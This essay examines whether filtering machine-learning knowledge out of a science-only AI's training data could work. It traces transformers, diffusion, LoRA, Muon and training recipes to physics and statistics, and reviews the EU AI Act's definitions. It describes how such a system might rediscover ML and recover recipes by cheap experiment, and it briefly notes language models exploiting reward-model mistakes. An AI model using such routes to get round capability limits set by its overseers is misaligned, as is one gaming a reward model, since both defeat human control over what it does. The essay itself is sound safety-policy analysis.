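J(ij) is the strength of the coupling between two atoms, and a positive coupling lowers the energy when their spins are aligned. Three hundred atoms have more possible arrangements than there are atoms in the observable universe. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) compares predicting how real materials behave from such a crude model to planning surgery with a stick figure, but adds that it often works.

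In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues at Los Alamos found a way to avoid computing the sum in Boltzmann's formula. Their method picks a spin at random and flips it if that would lower the energy. If the flip would raise the energy by ΔE, the method accepts it with probability e^(−ΔE/T), so at temperature 1 a flip that raises the energy by 2 units is accepted about 14% of the time. In the long run the simulation visits each arrangement as often as Boltzmann's formula requires. The sum isn't needed because it cancels in the ratio of two arrangements' probabilities.

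In 1978 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick modeled spin glasses, magnets in which some couplings favour agreement and others disagreement. No arrangement satisfies them all, so the energy forms a landscape with many separate valleys. Four years later the physicist John Hopfield used valleys like these to store memories. In his network, each node adds up weighted signals from the others and switches on if the total is positive:

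h(i) = Σ w(ij) × s(j)

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), on the prize Hopfield shared with Geoffrey Hinton, notes that the same expression describes the magnetic field acting on an atom in a solid, and that Hopfield's energy function is the one physicists use for magnets.

A network of four nodes can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), written in the physicists' notation of +1 and −1, and recover it from a damaged copy. Hopfield set the weights by a rule from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Here the weight w(ij) between nodes i and j is the product of their values in the pattern. If the last value is damaged, the network starts from (+1, +1, −1, +1). The signal at the fourth node is then (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3, so the node switches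 to −1 and restores the pattern. The energy falls from 0 to −6. In a larger network, a misspelled word would move to the lower-energy state of the correct word in the same way.

How far Hopfield had to go beyond the physics is disputed. Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnetized Memories*, call his construction "far from any straightforward application" of the spin glass model. The energy valleys of a spin glass lie in random places, so Hopfield needed Hebb's rule to place them where he wanted memories. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's model also describes which states are probable, not how the system moves between them, so he needed a rule of motion that leads from a partial pattern to a complete one. The Academy, however, cites six papers on networks inspired by magnetic systems, published between 1955 and 1978, so at least the general idea occurred to several people who knew the physics.

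Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others then made the network random. Their Boltzmann machine, developed between 1983 and 1985, visits states with Boltzmann's probabilities and has hidden nodes, which correspond to nothing in the data and let the machine represent more complicated patterns. Maximum likelihood gives its learning rule:

change in w(ij) ∝ average of s(i)s(j) on the data − average of s(i)s(j) when running freely

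A physicist studying a magnet usually starts with the couplings and works out how the magnet behaves. Training a Boltzmann machine reverses the problem, because it means looking for couplings that produce the observed behaviour. This reversal was a real change, but it is no longer unique to machine learning. Biologists now infer couplings in much the same way from collections of related proteins, to find out which parts of a protein touch.

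Each learning step in a Boltzmann machine required two long simulations, and the Academy says the machine was of limited use at first. Hinton later worked with a restricted version, in which links run only between visible and hidden nodes, and found a much faster approximate learning rule. In the 2000s he used this version to train deep networks one layer at a time. Other methods have since replaced that procedure, so a developer can train a language model today without knowing about Boltzmann machines.

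### Diffusion models

Image generators took more from physics and kept it. In 1908 Paul Langevin described the motion of a particle in a fluid as a steady pull plus random kicks from the surrounding molecules. If the particle has a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1, the pull towards lower energy is also the slope of the log-probability, known in machine learning as the score (a different quantity from the scores that go into softmax). *CODE* (2024), a paper on image editing, gives the update as:

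new x = x + ε × score(x) + √(2ε) × noise

For a bell curve with centre 0 and spread 1, the score is −x. With a step size ε of 0.1, a particle at x = 2 moves 0.2 towards the centre and receives a random kick of typical size 0.45. After many small steps, its position is a fair sample from the curve. The same procedure would produce realistic photographs if the score for photographs were known, but nobody can write down a formula for it.

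In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) trained a network to turn noise into data. They gradually added noise to each training image until only noise remained, much as a drop of ink spreads through water, and trained the network to undo each step. The method relies on a 1949 result that if the steps are small enough, the reverse of each step has the same form as the forward step. For bell-shaped noise, the network therefore only has to predict a mean and a spread at each step, which turns estimating the distribution of all images into a long series of regression problems.

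In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, published a related method that learns the score at many levels of noise. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*, he had not known about diffusion models until Jascha Sohl-Dickstein emailed him about the connection. The mathematics behind both methods was older. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) builds on Anderson's 1982 theorem that a diffusion process run backwards is also a diffusion process, which one can simulate once the score is known at every time.

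The pictures became good when *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) combined the two lines of work and had the network predict the noise itself. For example, scaling a pixel of brightness 0.8 by 0.8 and adding 0.6 times a random number, here −0.5, gives 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. The network receives 0.34, the rest of the noisy image and the noise level, and should output −0.5. Its loss is the squared difference between its output and −0.5.

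Ho and colleagues derived a loss from probability theory in which each noise level has its own weight. Dropping the weights improved a measure of the distance between generated and real images from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better) on a standard collection of small photographs. The exact weighted loss was still better for compressing the images, and the unweighted loss made training unstable when the network instead predicted the mean of the less noisy image. Ho and colleagues explained that dropping the weights makes the network concentrate on the noisier, harder images. But they had no reason from thermodynamics to expect that the theoretically correct loss would produce worse pictures.

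*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives diffusion models in three ways, and all three rest on the Fokker–Planck equation. Physicists use this equation to calculate how a cloud of particles drifts and spreads. The monograph runs to more than 450 pages and leaves out architectures, training practices and recipes for large-scale training because those change quickly. Much of what remains is probability and differential equations that a statistical physicist could follow.

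Physicists had Langevin's equation for a century but did not use it to generate photographs. They had no reason to, and until recently nobody had a network that could learn the score. Two groups then found closely related methods within four years. The mathematics seems to have been easy to work out for anyone who had both the aim and a good network, though both groups already worked in machine learning.

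### Attention as a weighted average

Attention is the operation at the core of the transformer, and it has the form of a statistical method from 1964. Suppose a geologist wants to estimate the arsenic in groundwater at a certain spot. A well at the spot reads 10 micrograms per litre, and wells 1.41 and 2 kilometres away read 20 and 40. The readings are noisy, so it makes sense to average them, with more weight on the nearer ones. Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a method that, in its most familiar version, uses these weights:

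weight(i) = e^(−distance(i)²/2h²) / Σ e^(−distance(j)²/2h²)

The bandwidth h controls how quickly a well's influence fades with distance. With h equal to 1 kilometre, the exponents are 0, −1 and −2, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as in the Boltzmann example. The estimate is 15.1.

A transformer computes a similar average over words. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the model has to connect "it" with "cat". It turns each word into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, then compares the query for "it" with the keys of the words it can draw on and averages their values:

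output = Σ softmax(q·k(i)/√d) × v(i)

Here q·k(i) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the query and the key, and d is the number of entries in each. If training has gone well, "cat" receives most of the weight.

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) derives softmax attention from kernel regression with Gaussian weights of bandwidth h. If every query q and key k has length 1, half the squared distance between them equals 1 − q·k. Substituting this into the Gaussian weights produces a constant factor that cancels, leaving a softmax with temperature h². The usual division by √d, where d is the dimension of the keys, therefore corresponds to a bandwidth of d^¼, or about 2.8 when d is 64. Ordinary transformers do not fix the lengths of queries and keys, so longer keys receive more weight than the Gaussian formula would give them,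 and the match is close but not exact.

The main difference is in how nearness is measured. The distance between two wells depends only on their locations, but a transformer measures nearness with queries and keys that it learns to compute during training. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) draws the same contrast, between a similarity that depends only on distance and one learned from the outcomes to be predicted. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the transformer to economists as a smoother "whose kernel the optimizer tunes" to its task, and says this makes the transformer's success less mysterious.

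Learning the distance is a modest extension for a statistician, who already adjusts bandwidths to fit the data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that calls the 1964 method an "early precursor" of attention, sets this as an exercise using stochastic gradient descent. But the extension took fifty years. Modern attention came out of work on machine translation in 2014, and the decision to build a whole language model around it followed in 2017. In *Dense Associative Memory in Machine Learning*, a talk at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a theoretical physicist remarks that transformers succeeded in practice before they attracted theorists, while for Hopfield networks the order was roughly the reverse. Deriving attention from the older method after the fact is weak evidence that anyone would have reached it that way.

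Someone who already knows about attention, however, can use the old statistics to design new forms of it. Statisticians have long used weighting curves that drop to exactly zero beyond some distance. Santos and colleagues replaced the bell curve with several of these and obtained forms of attention that ignore irrelevant words entirely, including some that other researchers had invented separately. In tests on a variant of the transformer, these did about as well as the standard form or better. A science-only AI that learned of attention from a single stray document could use its knowledge of statistics to improve the design.

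### Low-rank matrices and Muon

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Tables of scientific data often contain much less information than their size suggests. A chemist who measures 1,000 mixtures at 500 wavelengths has 500,000 readings, but if the mixtures contain only three compounds, multiplying two tables with a total of 4,500 numbers reproduces the readings, apart from noise. One table gives the amount of each compound in each mixture, and the other gives the spectrum of each compound. A table that factors like this has low rank, in this case 3. Carl Eckart and Gale Young showed in 1936 how to find the best approximation to a matrix at any given rank.

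Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, applies this to fine-tuning, the later training that specializes a model. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. They leave the original matrix W alone and learn only a correction:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a correction of rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. Any chemist who works with spectra knows this factorization and might well try it on W itself. Hu and colleagues guessed instead that the change to W would have low rank even if W did not, and they had to train networks to find out whether they were right.

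The Muon optimizer uses linear algebra to decide how a matrix of weights should move. Every matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. In training, the averaged gradient of a layer tends to have a few large singular values and many small ones, so an ordinary step mostly follows a few directions. Muon brings all the singular values close to 1 before taking the step. An exact calculation would be slow, but the Newton–Schulz iteration, a standard tool of numerical analysis, needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. In its classical form, Xᵀ being X with rows and columns exchanged, it repeats:

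new X = 1.5X − 0.5(XXᵀ)X

Quantum chemists use close relatives of this iteration in calculations on large molecules. Muon's version has an extra term and different coefficients:

new X = 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Both formulas act on each singular value separately, so it is easy to follow what happens to one that starts at 0.1:

| Step | Classical iteration | Muon's iteration |
|---|---|---|
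| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The classical iteration converges slowly to 1. Muon's gets close in two steps and then keeps fluctuating, which most numerical analysts would regard as a defect. Muon normally stops after five steps, and training tolerates the error. NequIP, a chemistry package for training networks that predict the forces between atoms, contains a copy of Muon's code. According to a comment in that copy, the coefficients maximize the slope at zero so that small values grow quickly, a choice made for empirical reasons. A filter that removed every copy of Muon's code would also remove this part of NequIP.

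The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, similarly combines derivation with experience. One option for Muon multiplies the step size by 0.2 × √(the larger dimension of the matrix). The square root follows from linear algebra, since the entries of a matrix whose singular values are all 1 get smaller as the matrix grows. The 0.2 matches the size of the steps that AdamW, a variant of Adam, usually takes in practice, so that developers can reuse settings they have already tuned.

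Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024, after it did well in an informal contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It needs fewer steps than AdamW, though each step takes more computation. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which proposes a faster way to run Muon's iteration, says that Muon is becoming the optimizer of choice for leading language models, citing Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as examples. A numerical analyst asked to equalize singular values could quickly supply a suitable iteration, but would have no particular reason to think that equalizing them helps a language model learn.

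### Whether sharing a formula means sharing a field

One can accept all these correspondences and still deny that they blur any boundary between the fields. Accountants and physicists both use arithmetic, but that does not qualify a physicist to audit a company. Berloff and Laussy, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, describe the award to Hopfield and Hinton as the first physics prize to go far outside the subject's usual scope. By their account, the prize honoured a topic in computer science and did not make neural networks part of physics.

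The philosopher Paul Humphreys explains such overlaps by arguing that the quantitative sciences rely on a fairly small number of mathematical templates, which scientists carry from one subject to another. *Magnets, spins, and neurons* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2014) uses the Ising model as its main example, since researchers have applied it to many systems other than magnets. A common template is not enough to merge two fields, because most of quantitative science shares templates and its subjects still have separate journals and university departments.

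This objection is correct about fields, and it shows that shared mathematics alone cannot settle the definition test. A classifier could sort by purpose, counting Boltzmann's formula as science when the states are molecules and as machine learning when they are tokens. But the proposal for a science-only AI is meant to withhold an ability. If the boundary follows purpose, the system keeps the formula and lacks only its use in language models, so the protection depends on how hard that use is to discover.

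Humphreys thinks transferring a template can be fairly mechanical, because a scientist can sometimes check directly whether its assumptions hold for a new system without knowing anything about the field the template came from. Knuuttila and Loettgers reply that scientists also need a concept that lets them see the new system as a case of something familiar. For Hopfield that concept was collective behaviour, in which many simple parts together do what no single part can. If they are right, a system that knows only formulas would often miss the connection, but a science-only AI would know more than formulas, because collective behaviour is a concept from physics and appears in the same papers as the equations.

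The comparison with accounting is also imperfect because what accountants know beyond arithmetic is largely convention, set by legislators and professional bodies, which no experiment would reveal. Researchers found the unweighted diffusion loss and Muon's coefficients by trying alternatives on a computer and keeping what worked. A system that can run simulations for a chemist also has the tools to run such experiments.

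## What machine learning knows beyond the general tools

By 1986 researchers had nearly all the mathematics that a neural network needs, including the backward pass, gradient descent with momentum, maximum likelihood and Boltzmann's formula. Yet deep networks did not overtake other image recognition methods until 2012, and useful chatbots took another decade. Slow hardware caused part of the delay. A leading supercomputer of 1990 did roughly 10 billion operations a second, so a run of 10¹⁹ operations, which now counts as a small experiment, would have taken it about thirty years. Large collections of digital text and labelled pictures did not exist either. But researchers also lacked knowledge, most of which was not in any textbook on calculus or statistics.

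### Prediction as the aim

Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) is the classic account of how machine learning departs from statistics. Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, described two cultures. People in the first assume a formula for how nature produces the data, estimate its parameters and interpret them. People in the second treat nature as a black box and look for any function that predicts new cases well. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first.

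One of Breiman's consulting jobs shows the difference. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a way to tell from a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments it breaks into, whether it contained chlorine. The usual statistical methods were hard to adapt because spectra vary in length, so Breiman wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about spectra and fed them to an algorithm that builds a decision tree. He had 30,000 known compounds and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described decision trees to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

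A researcher's aim determines which results they will tolerate. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same error on new data. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to interpret the weights, but not for someone who only wants predictions. The people who took up neural networks in the 1980s were mostly young computer scientists, physicists and engineers who only wanted predictions. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls that the computer scientists largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded.

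However, a filter could not withhold the aim of accurate prediction from a science-only AI. Breiman's examples involved toxic chemicals and smog, and he noted that industrial statisticians had worked this way for decades under other names. A system that screens compounds for toxicity would judge its models by their predictions without being told to.

### Double descent

The textbook warning against too many parameters applies only to models below a certain size, as Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. According to one textbook they quote, a model with no training error will "typically generalize poorly". As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises to a peak, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Beyond the peak, the error falls again, often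 below its earlier minimum, a pattern they named double descent. In one test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a model with 10,000 adjustable features was useless at telling digits apart, while much larger models beat the best small one.

Extra parameters can make a model's predictions less sensitive to errors in its features. Suppose a model has to reproduce a reading of 1 from a single feature whose value is 0.1. The weight must be 10, so an error of 0.1 in the feature shifts a later prediction by 1. With a second feature whose value is 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99, and the same error in the first feature now shifts the prediction by only 0.01. Belkin and colleagues deliberately chose the smallest weights in the digit test, and they suspect that ordinary network training favours small weights by itself.

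Double descent is weaker evidence for a separate body of knowledge than it looks. Anyone who followed the textbook would have stopped before the second descent, but physicists had already found it by 1989. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to an experiment that Vallet and colleagues published in a physics journal that year, and to a proof for particular cases soon afterwards. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with simple linear models and argues that decades-old theory already explains it. That theory limits a model's error according to how far the model can be compressed, not how many parameters it has. Wilson does think that deep learning is unusual in other ways, such as its ability to learn its own features. A science-only AI that had read the physics journals would still know about double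 descent.

### Recipes for stable training

Recipe knowledge is the better evidence. A network with a suitable loss and an exact gradient can still fail to train, and the failures get worse as networks grow. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) lists exploding or vanishing gradients, insufficient memory and impossibly slow training.

Initialization, the choice of starting weights, is the recipe closest to ordinary statistics. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size 1, positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the total is about √1,000, or 32. Ten such layers multiply the signal by 10¹⁵. Starting weights of size 1/√1,000 keep the signal near 1, but a steady signal does not guarantee good learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lazy" regime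 in which a very wide network fits its data while its weights hardly move, so it never forms useful internal features. Shrinking the network's output at the start forces the weights to change more.

Normalization rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Given the values 2, 4 and 6, it subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, which gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Without it, the numbers drift in size as the weights change, and many deep networks train only with very small steps or not at all. Statisticians routinely standardize variables too, but they do it before fitting a model, not at every layer inside it. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the best-known early version in 2015. Later experiments disputed their explanation of why it works, and *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists this as an open question.

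Residual connections solved a different puzzle. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its own training data, so overfitting could not be the cause. They changed each block of layers to add its result to its input:

new x = x + f(x)

If f has a slope of 0.01, thirty plain layers shrink the error signal by a factor of 10⁶⁰. Thirty residual layers multiply it by 1.01³⁰, or about 1.35. People who simulate physical systems use the same formula as a time step, in which the new state is the old state plus a small change. The analogy does not determine how small the change should be. Simon and colleagues compare dividing each layer's contribution by the depth with dividing it by the square root of the depth. Transformers trained under the two rules reach different kinds of solution, and theorists do not yet know which rule matters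 more.

Learning-rate warm-up begins training with tiny steps and increases them over the first few hundred or thousand. (The learning rate is another name for the step size.) To see the danger of large steps, take the loss ½hx², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. Gradient descent gives:

new x = (1 − step size × h) × old x

When gradient descent minimizes hx²/2 with curvature h = 10, a step size of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step, but a step size of 0.25 multiplies x by −1.5 each time, so the error grows. Early in training a network, the curvature can be high, and Adam's running averages are based on only a few gradients. Full-sized steps then can push the weights to a point from which training never recovers. Warm-up reduces this risk by starting with small steps and gradually increasing them, and developers usually choose its length by trying several.

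The formula suggests keeping the step size below 2/h throughout training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues discovered in 2021 that when networks are trained on all their data at every step, the curvature rises until it hovers around 2 divided by the step size, which puts the step size at about this limit. The loss keeps falling anyway, even though a numerical analyst would have expected the run to diverge. Simon and colleagues describe the explanation theorists have since worked out, that oscillations in the weights push them towards flatter regions.

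### Recipes for size, data and feedback

Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. Scaling laws guide this choice. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, in which the loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) traces them from work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 to influential measurements by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Kaplan's fit implied that a developer with ten times the computation should train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text.

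That advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs needed similar amounts of computation. Later researchers, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes, blamed the error on Kaplan's use of small models, a parameter count that left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and the same length of warm-up for every run.

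Scaling laws remain largely empirical. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict their exponents, though *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) attempts to do so. The best balance between model size and amount of training text also depends on what the model is for. According to Patel and Han, leading developers now train on up to 100 times more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

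Data mixture, the proportion of each kind of text in the training data, has even less theory behind it. Nobody can calculate the right mixture from first principles, and a developer who gets it wrong ends up with a model that is good at the wrong tasks. Patel and Han trained small models on the Pile, a public collection that combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, patents and legal opinions. These models did worse than ones trained on a much smaller set of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, probably because the test consisted of fairly easy questions in everyday English.

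Training from human feedback addresses another failure. A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a second model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic curve again, which statisticians were using for paired comparisons in the 1950s. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. Without that restriction, the language model learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring model. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

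### How much the knowledge contributed

Several groups have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from knowledge. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computation by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

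Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, reaching a factor of 29 at the harder of two targets they report. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
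| From Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

If this is right, the most valuable published knowledge consists of two ideas: using a transformer, and increasing model size and training text together. A filter that blocked hundreds of papers on minor refinements but missed one mention of both ideas would withhold little of value. However, the figures depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that it covers about five orders of magnitude, and that better data could explain much of the measured progress instead.

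Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, and Patel and Han tested this claim. They combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. They warn against concluding that the recipes mattered less, because many of them exist to keep very large runs from breaking down and solve problems that never arise in small runs.

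Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used regression to separate the effects of training computation, release date and developer on the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computation accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The computation used to train them had grown by a factor of nearly 5,000, while progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Know-how mattered more below the top, and the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much from its computation as small developers did. Even within the same company, the efficiency of models differed by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The regression cannot separate the effect of better training methods from that of better data or tuning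 aimed at the test. But any part of the difference that comes from unpublished knowledge would be missing from a science-only AI's training data with or without a filter.

All these measures leave something out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) notes that training from human feedback changes what a model does in a way that can't be expressed as a saving in computation. Knowledge and computing power also depend on each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. In that case, a science-only AI that rediscovered the transformer would gain much less from it on a small computer than on a large one.

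### A recipe that became a theorem

What counts as recipe knowledge changes as theory improves. The step size is a good example. In a conventionally designed network, the best step size shrinks as the layers get wider, so a value found on a small model is too large for a wider one. Searching again at full size could mean repeating the most expensive training run many times. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu published a solution, maximal update parametrization, which sets the starting weights and step sizes so that a very wide network learns as much as possible at each step without becoming unstable.

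The starting weights have size 1/√width, as in ordinary initialization, because random terms mostly cancel. The changes made in training do not cancel. Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the effects of these changes add up in proportion to the width itself. Ten thousand effects of size 1 come to 10,000, where random signs would leave only about 100. Each weight should therefore move by an amount proportional to 1/width. Since Adam moves every weight by roughly the step size, the rule for the middle layers is:

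step size for the large network = step size for the small one × (small width / large width)

If a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) states the same rule. Yang and colleagues used the method to tune a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion.

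A mathematician who knew what a network was could follow this derivation without having trained one. But the theory gives only the ratio, and someone still has to find the 0.004 by experiment. The mathematical support is also incomplete. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best step size settles to a constant as width grows, but only for networks without nonlinear functions. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether settings also carry over to deeper networks. It adds that Katie Everett and colleagues questioned the assumption about matching directions and found an alternative that works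 at least as well.

Physicists already use maximal update parametrization. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) trains networks to replace slow calculations of particle collisions. It explains the method and uses it to transfer a step size tuned on a small network to larger ones, though the largest became unstable. A filter that kept particle physics papers would therefore also keep this explanation.

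Simon and colleagues expect many more recipes to follow from a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modeled on physics, though they concede that theory still plays little part in daily practice. If they are right, a list of recipes to withhold will go out of date as mathematicians derive more of them from the general tools. The step-size example does not prove that a system could make such derivations unaided, because Yang and Hu already knew that wide networks work and that their step sizes cause trouble.

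### Recipes that have to be tried

Many recipes still have no derivation. UK AISI's list of unexplained practices also includes particular batch sizes, learning-rate schedules and momentum. A science-only AI could not derive the right values from calculus, but finding them by experiment can be easy. It could train ten small networks, each with a different step size, and keep the step size that gives the lowest loss, much as Richardson did when he tuned Adam for seismic data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this works so well in AI because developers can measure a result and optimize for it directly, which improves performance without a mature theory. Practical and ethical limits prevent doctors from working that way. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers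 could find simply by testing.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that helps at large scale may look modest or even harmful in a small test. Small experiments can also miss errors like Kaplan's, which Byrnes suggests lasted until 2022 because it made little difference before runs became huge and because finding it took many expensive runs. A science-only AI with a modest computer could therefore recover a good initialization in minutes and still choose the wrong balance of model size and data for a large successor. For recipes of this second kind, limiting the system's computing power may protect more than filtering what it reads.

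## How laws and catalogues separate machine learning from statistics

A developer who wants to filter machine learning out of training data needs a rule for recognising it. Lawmakers, export-control officials and the people who run archives of scientific papers have written such rules for their own purposes. Most had trouble covering neural networks without also covering ordinary statistics.

### The European Union's change of definition

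The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in 2021. Article 3(1) of the draft, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), covered software that was developed with a technique listed in an annex and that generates outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries: machine learning, including deep learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists; and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

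That last entry covers most of the general tools. A program that fits a reaction rate by least squares and predicts the next measurement would have been an AI system, and so would one that forecasts sales with a running average. Minimize Regret's *AI Regulation* (2021), a personal blog post, said of the list, "It includes everything, and that's great!" Christofides objected to the same breadth in *The EU wants to regulate statistics*.

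The draft set its boundary by content, naming the techniques it covered, and a developer could have followed it fairly easily. But a model trained only on material that excluded those techniques would not have been able to fit a curve.

The presidency of the Council of the EU redrafted the opening articles and the first three annexes after 18 member states sent written comments. The law that came into force in August 2024 has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. Recital 12, in the law's preamble, states that inferring includes deriving models from data and that the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or systems that only execute rules written by people.

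The new definition does not mention statistics, but fitting a line to measurements derives a model from data, so the European Commission had to explain whether that counts as AI. It approved draft guidelines on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

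### Linear regression and a small network under the guidelines

Suppose a chemical plant has two programs that predict the rate of a reaction from its temperature. One is a linear regression, which fits a straight line by least squares. The other is a neural network with ten units in its middle layer, trained on the same measurements.

The Commission divides the legal definition into seven elements, and the two programs do equally well on all of them:

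- Both run on a machine.
- Both produce an output that nobody specified exactly, which the Commission accepts as autonomy even when a person supplies the inputs.
- Neither adapts after deployment, but that element is optional.
- Both have an explicit objective. The Commission gives the optimisation of a cost function as an example, and a sum of squared errors is a cost function.
- Both infer a model from examples paired with correct answers, which the Commission calls supervised learning.
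- Both output predictions.
- Both influence a physical environment if an operator uses the predictions to set the heating.

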